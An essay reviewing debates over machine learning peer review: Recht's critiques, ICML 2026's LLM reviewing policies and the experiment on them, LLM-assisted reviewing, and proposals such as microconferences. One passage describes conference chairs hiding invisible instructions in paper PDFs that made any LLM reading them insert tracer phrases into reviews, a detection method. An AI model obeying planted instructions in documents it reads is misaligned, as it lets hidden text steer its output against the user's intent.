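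Hullman gives the best reply in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) and the comments below it. Hullman doesn't want significance tests either, and calls the checklist "crazy long". But machine learning researchers often compare methods in a few settings and then imply that theirs should replace all earlier ones. Hullman asks what would tone down the hype if better reporting of uncertainty isn't part of the answer.

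Open code is a good answer when readers can rerun the work, but it is less useful for a model that takes a large company's computers to train. Chance matters most in small tests. A model that answers 9 of 15 questions correctly has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a rival that answers 10 may have done so by chance. This uncertainty matters if a paper claims to have the better model, but not if the question is whether a machine can solve such problems at all. Recht's complaint about coin flipping needs the same kind of statistics, because we have to know how often two coins would agree before we can say that reviewers do no better.

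In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes on the role of statistics* (2025), Andrew Gelman calls the checklist "absolutely nuts" but objects to Recht's description of statistics as "a bunch of arbitrary rules", since a bad checklist doesn't discredit the whole subject. Gelman values preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they see the results, but wouldn't make it compulsory. Recht quoted that position with strong approval. Hullman complained in the comments that Recht had made her a strawman by grouping her with the checklist's defenders.

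Recht's attack on the checklist mostly fits his 2017 call for controlled experiments, since a form about error bars doesn't produce them. But he now sounds more favorable to trial and error, which he complained about in 2017. He credits the field's big advances to people following what felt right.

### ICML's two policies on LLMs

In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain how ICML decided whether reviewers for its 2026 conference could use LLMs. They surveyed past reviewers twice, got 150 and 74 replies, and found opinion divided, so they created two policies. Policy A bans LLMs, while Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, and reviewers could say which policy they preferred.

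Recht makes fun of basing policy on 74 replies, and the survey was indeed a poor guide. About half the respondents said that as authors they would require the ban, but authors required it for only 29 percent of papers. The mistake probably did little harm, because the organisers let people choose.

To catch reviewers who used LLMs anyway, the chairs then hid instructions in each paper's PDF. The instructions were invisible to a human reader and told an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. The chairs drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by accident. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the chairs caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. This led to the 497 rejections.

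Recht gets some details wrong. He reports 33,000 submissions, but the fact sheet from ICML (2026) lists 24,661. He correctly reports about 800 flagged reviews and 500 rejected papers, but later refers to 800 rejected papers. The committee rejected only the papers for which an offending reviewer was the designated reciprocal reviewer, not every paper that person had co-authored, as Recht says.

These slips don't affect his main argument. Recht thinks organisers keep making the review process more onerous, which leads people to hand the work to LLMs. He expects next year's reviewers to check for hidden instructions first. Computer science program committees used to be small groups who met in person and discussed every paper. He says their members are now bureaucrats who write "ornate policies for the masses".

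### What happened under the ban

Recht wrote before the results of ICML's experiment came out. In it, Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either LLM policy and moved a random tenth of them to the one banning LLMs. They also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had no preference and whose papers all allowed LLMs, so that they could compare reviews of the same paper under different rules.

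The policy made almost no difference to decisions. The committee accepted 27.0 percent of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5 percent of the others, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer. Area chairs rated them very slightly higher across different papers, but not when they could compare reviews of the same paper.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The survey excluded reviewers who had already been caught. The organisers' trap had flagged only about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban, so it must have missed many violations.

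This supports Recht's view that such rules are hard to enforce. Kim and colleagues, several of whom helped run the conference, similarly suggest that organisers may do better with clear guidance, shared norms and incentives than with strict rules they can't enforce. Many reviewers in the survey blamed their workload, as Recht does. ICML tried one incentive, free registration for the top quarter of reviewers.

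But the ban did change how reviewers behaved. Kim and colleagues ran some of the reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Among randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the permissive policy. The program makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The nearly identical acceptance rates should reassure people who worry that LLM help makes reviewers too generous, and they are some evidence against the view that the ban improved decisions. However, two groups of reviewers can accept the same share of papers and still choose very different ones, so the experiment can't show whether either policy made acceptance depend less on chance.

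Recht calls the problems "unfixable without a dramatic teardown", but a smaller repair, giving reviewers automated feedback on their reviews, has had some success. Kim and colleagues cite a randomized study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27 percent of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which reviews had been revised found the revised ones more informative. Better reviews may not lead to more consistent decisions, but they are useful to authors.

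### Can LLMs do the judging?

In the same post, Recht discusses a talk by Mel Andrews, who thinks that supporters of LLM reviewing confuse two problems. The institutional problem is that reviewing is heavy, unpaid work that is shared unfairly. The epistemic problem is that reviewers fail to weed out invalid papers. LLMs might relieve people of the work, but Andrews argues that they can't solve the epistemic problem, because any connection between their text and the truth is accidental, so using them as reviewers would only add errors.

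Recht doesn't fully endorse this. He worries that good judgement may take experience that nobody can write down as rules, in which case more checks will only hinder it.

Bryan Wilder, an area chair at NeurIPS, disagrees with Andrews about what LLMs can do. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, he writes that LLMs now assess whether a paper is sound better than the average review does. He says they are better at catching errors in proofs and code, and less likely to misunderstand what a paper is about. He is comparing LLMs with the reviews he gets, most of which don't help him much in deciding on a paper. He doesn't claim that LLMs beat the best human reviewers, and he would like to see proper evaluations.

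I think Wilder has the better argument about soundness. If an LLM reliably finds a broken proof, an author can check the error, whatever the LLM's relationship to truth. Human reviewers are also not very good at finding errors. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4, now an old model, could find certain flaws. The ICML trial doesn't settle this, because both policies barred reviewers from letting an LLM judge the paper.

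Wilder is more wary of using LLMs to judge importance, because he worries that if everyone relies on a few similar models, researchers will all write to suit the same taste. He sees some good in the randomness of today's reviews, because it gives unusual ideas a chance. Cortes and Lawrence similarly suggest that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better that they don't all make the same ones. Wilder would let LLMs certify soundness and have researchers train separate models to recommend papers that suit their own tastes.

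Even checks for soundness can go wrong once authors know about them. Hullman is comfortable with software that looks for fake citations or missing code, but warns against treating statistical significance or successful replication as a general test of good science. Authors would start writing papers to pass the test, much as Recht fears they do with the checklist.

### The case for human reviewers

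Recht once asked on Twitter whether anyone had written a positive case for peer review. Dan Elton couldn't find a thorough one, so he wrote *A Defense of Peer Review*.

Elton concedes that reviewers miss many errors. In four studies, researchers planted errors in papers submitted to medical journals, and reviewers caught between 15 and 34 percent of them. He doesn't think we know whether that is worth it. He has stronger evidence that reviewers improve the papers they read. In a 2008 survey of 3,040 scientists, 90 percent agreed that peer review had improved their work, most often the writing and presentation. A 1994 study at a medical journal found improvements on 34 of 35 measures of quality. Some of the largest were in how authors discussed the limits of their findings, and in their use of error bars or confidence intervals. The improvement in discussing limits directly answers Hullman's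 question about hype. Using error bars is the habit that Recht mocks in the NeurIPS checklist.

Elton also thinks experts keep their colleagues from wasting time on exciting results that are wrong. When researchers posted online about LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor, specialists doubted it from the first day, but many laboratories dropped their work to investigate. That is a good argument for expert criticism, though the specialists criticized the claim in public, without a journal asking them to.

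Much of the evidence that reviewing improves papers comes from journals, where publication can take up to a year and authors revise their papers in response to reviewers before the editor decides. NeurIPS authors get a week or less to reply to reviewers, and after a rejection they may simply hope for a different committee next time.

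## Recht's alternative: small meetings that count

Recht would rather have researchers argue about a paper in person than send it to one committee after another. He ended his August 2026 post "The Least Agentic People Alive" with a call for action, saying that academics who dislike the present system can choose to do something else. ("Agentic" is tech slang for inclined to act on your own initiative.) In his next post, "Microconferences", he admitted that he had given no evidence for this claim and described what he would do instead.

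Recht wants academics to credit small meetings as they do publications, and such meetings already exist. Any professor with a little initiative can organise one, and places like the Simons Institute at Berkeley and the Santa Fe Institute host them. But academics treat them as "luxury goods", to enjoy once the papers, teaching, reviewing and committee work are done. Recht finds it absurd that a refereed conference paper looks better on a CV than having started a new line of research at a small meeting.

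### The history

Recht argues that academia has grown enormously since the Second World War while the ideal size of a conference has stayed the same. Most of his examples of small meetings come from AI. Researchers conceived the field at a small meeting at Dartmouth College and worked out its social implications and links to other disciplines at the Macy Conferences. ICML began as a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. Recht traces NeurIPS to "Hopfest", a series of workshops at Caltech where John Hopfield brought together neuroscientists, physicists and computer engineers.

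Dartmouth is mostly a good example, though the meeting did more to set an agenda than to produce results. John McCarthy and three colleagues sought funding for a two-month study by ten people, and the 1956 meeting gave artificial intelligence its name. But participants came and went over the summer, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had done most of the work on the most impressive program there, which proved theorems in logic, before they arrived.

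The history of NeurIPS is more awkward for Recht. By 1986 neural network researchers had a yearly invitation-only meeting in Snowbird, Utah, where some of them proposed NIPS as an open meeting to complement it. So the conference did grow out of small workshops, but its founders wanted something that didn't require an invitation.

All of Recht's examples are also successes, and nobody keeps a list of the small workshops that failed. Big conferences have successes too. Rahimi's alchemy talk, for example, would probably have started much less argument if he had given it to 20 people.

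Recht's oldest precedent is the Royal Society of London, where, he says, a paper counted as published only after someone, often not its author, had read it aloud and the audience had debated it. He sees traces of this in statistics, where journals print some papers with comments from other researchers and a reply from the authors. Economists circulate working papers for criticism, sometimes for years, before they publish. The Royal Society also screened papers, though. From 1752 a committee chose which of the papers read at its meetings to print, and outsiders needed a fellow to submit their papers for them.

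### From an idea to a web page

Recht is wary of starting with rules, because he thinks large organisations forget their mission, keep the rules, and end up with people gaming them. He starts with five values instead:

- Microconferences are for debating the best ideas. He writes, "Some things do not and cannot scale."
- They should bring together people who didn't know each other before. Organisers can invite their friends, but not only their friends.
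- The meeting should follow the idea as quickly as possible.
- Organising one should be easy. A parent institution could help with logistics, but it shouldn't need a permanent home or dedicated staff, and its few leaders should take turns.
- Participants should share what they found, though not always as a publication. Some conversation can go unrecorded, but they should lean towards writing things down.

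Recht proposes recording the meetings on plain web pages, modelled on the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a bare-bones online series that the computer scientist Neil Lawrence set up. A main page would list past meetings and let visitors search by title or participant. Each meeting would have its own page with the participants' names, a photo, and links to slides, videos or papers. The organisers would decide what to keep.

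The page could also show the participants' "blessing" of a paper on arXiv, the website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Authors can upload revised versions there, and the old ones stay available, so the blessing would apply to one version. Overlay journals already work like this, reviewing papers but linking to the copies on arXiv instead of hosting their own.

Suppose a researcher wonders in January whether AI coding agents would keep their ranking on new test problems, as image classifiers did in Recht's 2019 study. She invites 20 people, including agent developers, people who wrote the original tests, a statistician and a psychologist who designs exams. Half of them have never met. Three bring drafts already on arXiv.

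They meet for two days in March. She borrows a practice from the Royal Society and asks someone other than the author to present each draft. One draft turns out to depend on an unfair comparison, and its author drops the draft. The other two authors revise theirs, and the group approves the second versions. A week later she posts a page with the names, the photo, the slides, links to both papers and a list of questions nobody could answer.

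Archiving small meetings is realistic. Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (2026) published the papers from a conference in Tübingen 11 days after it ended, in a numbered volume with seven editors. The mathematics institute at Oberwolfach in Germany also publishes reports of its workshops. One report, *Modern and Emerging Phenomena in Machine Learning* (2026), covers the discussions and open problems. It is openly licensed and has a permanent identifier, so other researchers can cite it like a paper.

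### Who gets invited

*The Joy of Small Workshops* (2026) is a participant's account of a workshop in Oaxaca, Mexico. Its author calls small workshops a favourite kind of gathering, but also says that a big conference is a good place to keep up with trends and that anyone you want to talk to will almost certainly be there.

Newcomers and senior researchers also want different things from a conference. *What Size Should NeurIPS Be?* (2019) describes how senior researchers told its author, before a first conference, that anyone who wasn't skipping talks was doing it wrong. The author went to every talk anyway and understood the advice only later. Talks are useful to people who don't yet know the field or anyone in it. Once they do, they get more out of conversations, which is why conferences have so many long coffee breaks.

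A microconference is much like two days of informal conversation, so it best suits people who are already established. A student might learn more there than from any number of talks, but someone on the guest list must already have heard of them. NeurIPS reviewers' decisions may be noisy, but the reviewers don't see authors' names, and an unknown author can submit a paper without knowing anyone.

Recht's rule about inviting people who don't know each other helps a little, but the organiser may still know all of them well. Keeping a few seats for open applications would help more and fit his values.

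### Could 20-person meetings serve such a large field?

According to Raffel, NeurIPS received around 40,000 submissions in 2026. If 20 people can properly debate five papers at one meeting, 40,000 papers would take 8,000 meetings with 160,000 seats in total, which looks hopeless.

Recht's alternative looks more manageable if the meetings debate only as many papers as NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Debating 5,290 papers would take about 1,060 meetings with 21,000 seats in total, fewer than the 26,000 people who registered that year. But someone would still have to choose the papers, which reviewers now do inconsistently.

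Finding organisers may be easier than it sounds. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals for workshops, the one- or two-day meetings on special topics that follow the main programme, and had room for 102. The acceptance rate, 22 percent, was about as low as for papers. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review the proposals, and 353 agreed. This year it also limited each workshop to eight organisers and each person to two proposals, "to safeguard the quality of workshops".

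Microconferences could avoid most of this competition because they don't need rooms at NeurIPS. But the competition could return if a listing on the parent institution's web page became prestigious and somebody had to decide which meetings deserved one.

NeurIPS is also spreading out, but only geographically. This December it will use three sites for the first time, in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). If each site drew a third of last year's attendance, it would still have more than 8,000 people.

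Recht doesn't expect small meetings to handle everything that NeurIPS does now. He calls his proposal an initial path and says academics can't dismantle the current system overnight. The size of NeurIPS is a reason to doubt that microconferences could replace it, but his proposal can succeed without replacing it if a good small meeting becomes an acceptable substitute for some of the papers on a CV. If universities add microconferences to what they already expect, researchers will have more to do.

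### Will deans count them?

Recht refuses to design an "elaborate counting mechanism" that would make microconferences one more line on a publication list. He accepts that deans will keep using metrics and that scholars will have to produce something deans can recognise. He argues that papers from well-run microconferences will become valuable if enough academics want them.

Recht complains that computer scientists got their conference papers to count like journal articles, but their success is also the best evidence that a field can change what counts.

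But going first is risky for students. A tenured Berkeley professor can skip ICML and spend the time on a small meeting, but a PhD student who does the same may apply for jobs with two fewer papers than everyone else, and the hiring committee may never have heard of the meeting. Hiring committees would have to change how they judge candidates before students could safely skip conferences like ICML, and Recht's proposal gives the committees no particular reason to do so.

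His reluctance to count fits what he teaches. In *Beyond the Forecast*, Recht (2026) looks back on his autumn seminar about forecasting and tells his students that "the metric itself determines the algorithm". Once people choose how to score forecasts, he argues, the rest is mechanical. A score for microconferences could similarly shape what sort of microconferences people hold.

But Recht can't stop others, such as deans, from counting the blessed papers on the web pages. Friends would then have a reason to hold meetings and bless each other's work, much like the collusion rings that NeurIPS tries to break up. They wouldn't face NeurIPS's conflict-of-interest rules, and adding such rules would bring back the bureaucracy Recht wants to escape.

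This kind of cheating is harder because everyone who endorses a paper does so publicly, with their name and photo on the page, whereas conference reviewers are anonymous to authors and readers. Praising a bad paper could embarrass an endorser in front of people who know the subject, but the dean usually doesn't know it.

### Other repairs

Other researchers have proposed changes to address different faults. *Position*, led by Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford, is about published mistakes that go uncorrected. One of its examples is a paper that won an ICML prize in 2022 for a method of protecting privacy. Critics replied that a standard method worked better, and that the paper's proof assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove. Another paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

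Journals can force a retraction or print a correction. The big machine learning conferences mostly leave that to the authors, so critics post on social media, where the most popular person may win the argument. Schaeffer and his co-authors want the conferences to run a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with proper peer review in which the criticised authors could take part. They chose the name because a reproducible experiment can still be presented in a misleading way.

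Schaeffer and his co-authors agree with Recht that reforming reviewing is impractical, partly because reviewers have only a few weeks to find deep flaws. But Recht wants to build something outside the conferences, while they want to use the conferences' prestige to reward criticism. Their track would probably do more than Recht's small meetings to correct a wrong paper that everyone already cites. It would also add another kind of paper for people to write and review.

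The closest thing to it so far is the ML Reproducibility Challenge (2026), a long-running event that is an official NeurIPS track this year. On 10 December its participants will present 16 papers, many of them attempts to repeat published work. One award-winning paper, by Schaeffer and two of his co-authors on *Position*, criticises the claims made for min-p, a method for choosing an LLM's next word.

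Iversen, Nasri and colleagues won the Best Paper award for *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They had LLM agents compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with the authors' code. They could retrieve code for 87 of the papers, and the agents reported 609 discrepancies in it, most often missing code or a mismatch between what the paper described and what the code did. The agents could find the code behind every result they traced for only 8 percent of the papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the reported problems and judged fewer than 2 percent of them wrong. This is a problem for Recht's view that sharing code can replace a checklist, since most of these authors shared code and the agents still couldn't trace all the results. A meeting of 20 people would also struggle to do this kind of checking.

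Raffel is more worried about papers that take almost no human effort. He lists three ideas, roughly from most to least ridiculous. The first is a print-only journal that accepts only handwritten submissions, including the diagrams. Someone could still copy out an AI's paper by hand, but it would be tedious. The second is a fully automatic journal whose AI reviewers would accept or reject papers within minutes for a modest fee. He thinks acceptance there could show that a paper meets the most basic requirements, and that the journal might draw AI-written papers away from human reviewers.

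His third idea, the retrospective conference, is the most similar to Recht's. Instead of taking submissions, committee members would nominate researchers who had published something influential in the past year or so, check one another's nominations, and invite the winners to speak, preferably about what they are doing next. Waiting a year makes sense given how badly the 2014 NIPS scores predicted citations among accepted papers. But a committee that looks for impact will mostly find people who are already noticed, and microconferences would be much better for helping researchers while an idea is still half-formed, which this format doesn't do.

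The NeurIPS Journal Track deals with the rush before deadlines. Besides the TMLR papers, this year's track has 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. The track is the least radical of these changes and the easiest to adopt because a journal article already counts on a CV, which is also why it does little about the pressure to publish.

### Has anyone held one?

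In August Recht wrote that he hoped to "lead by doing" that semester. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report of him or anyone else holding a meeting called a microconference. A meeting of twenty people could easily go unnoticed, but one that followed his fifth value should have left a web page.
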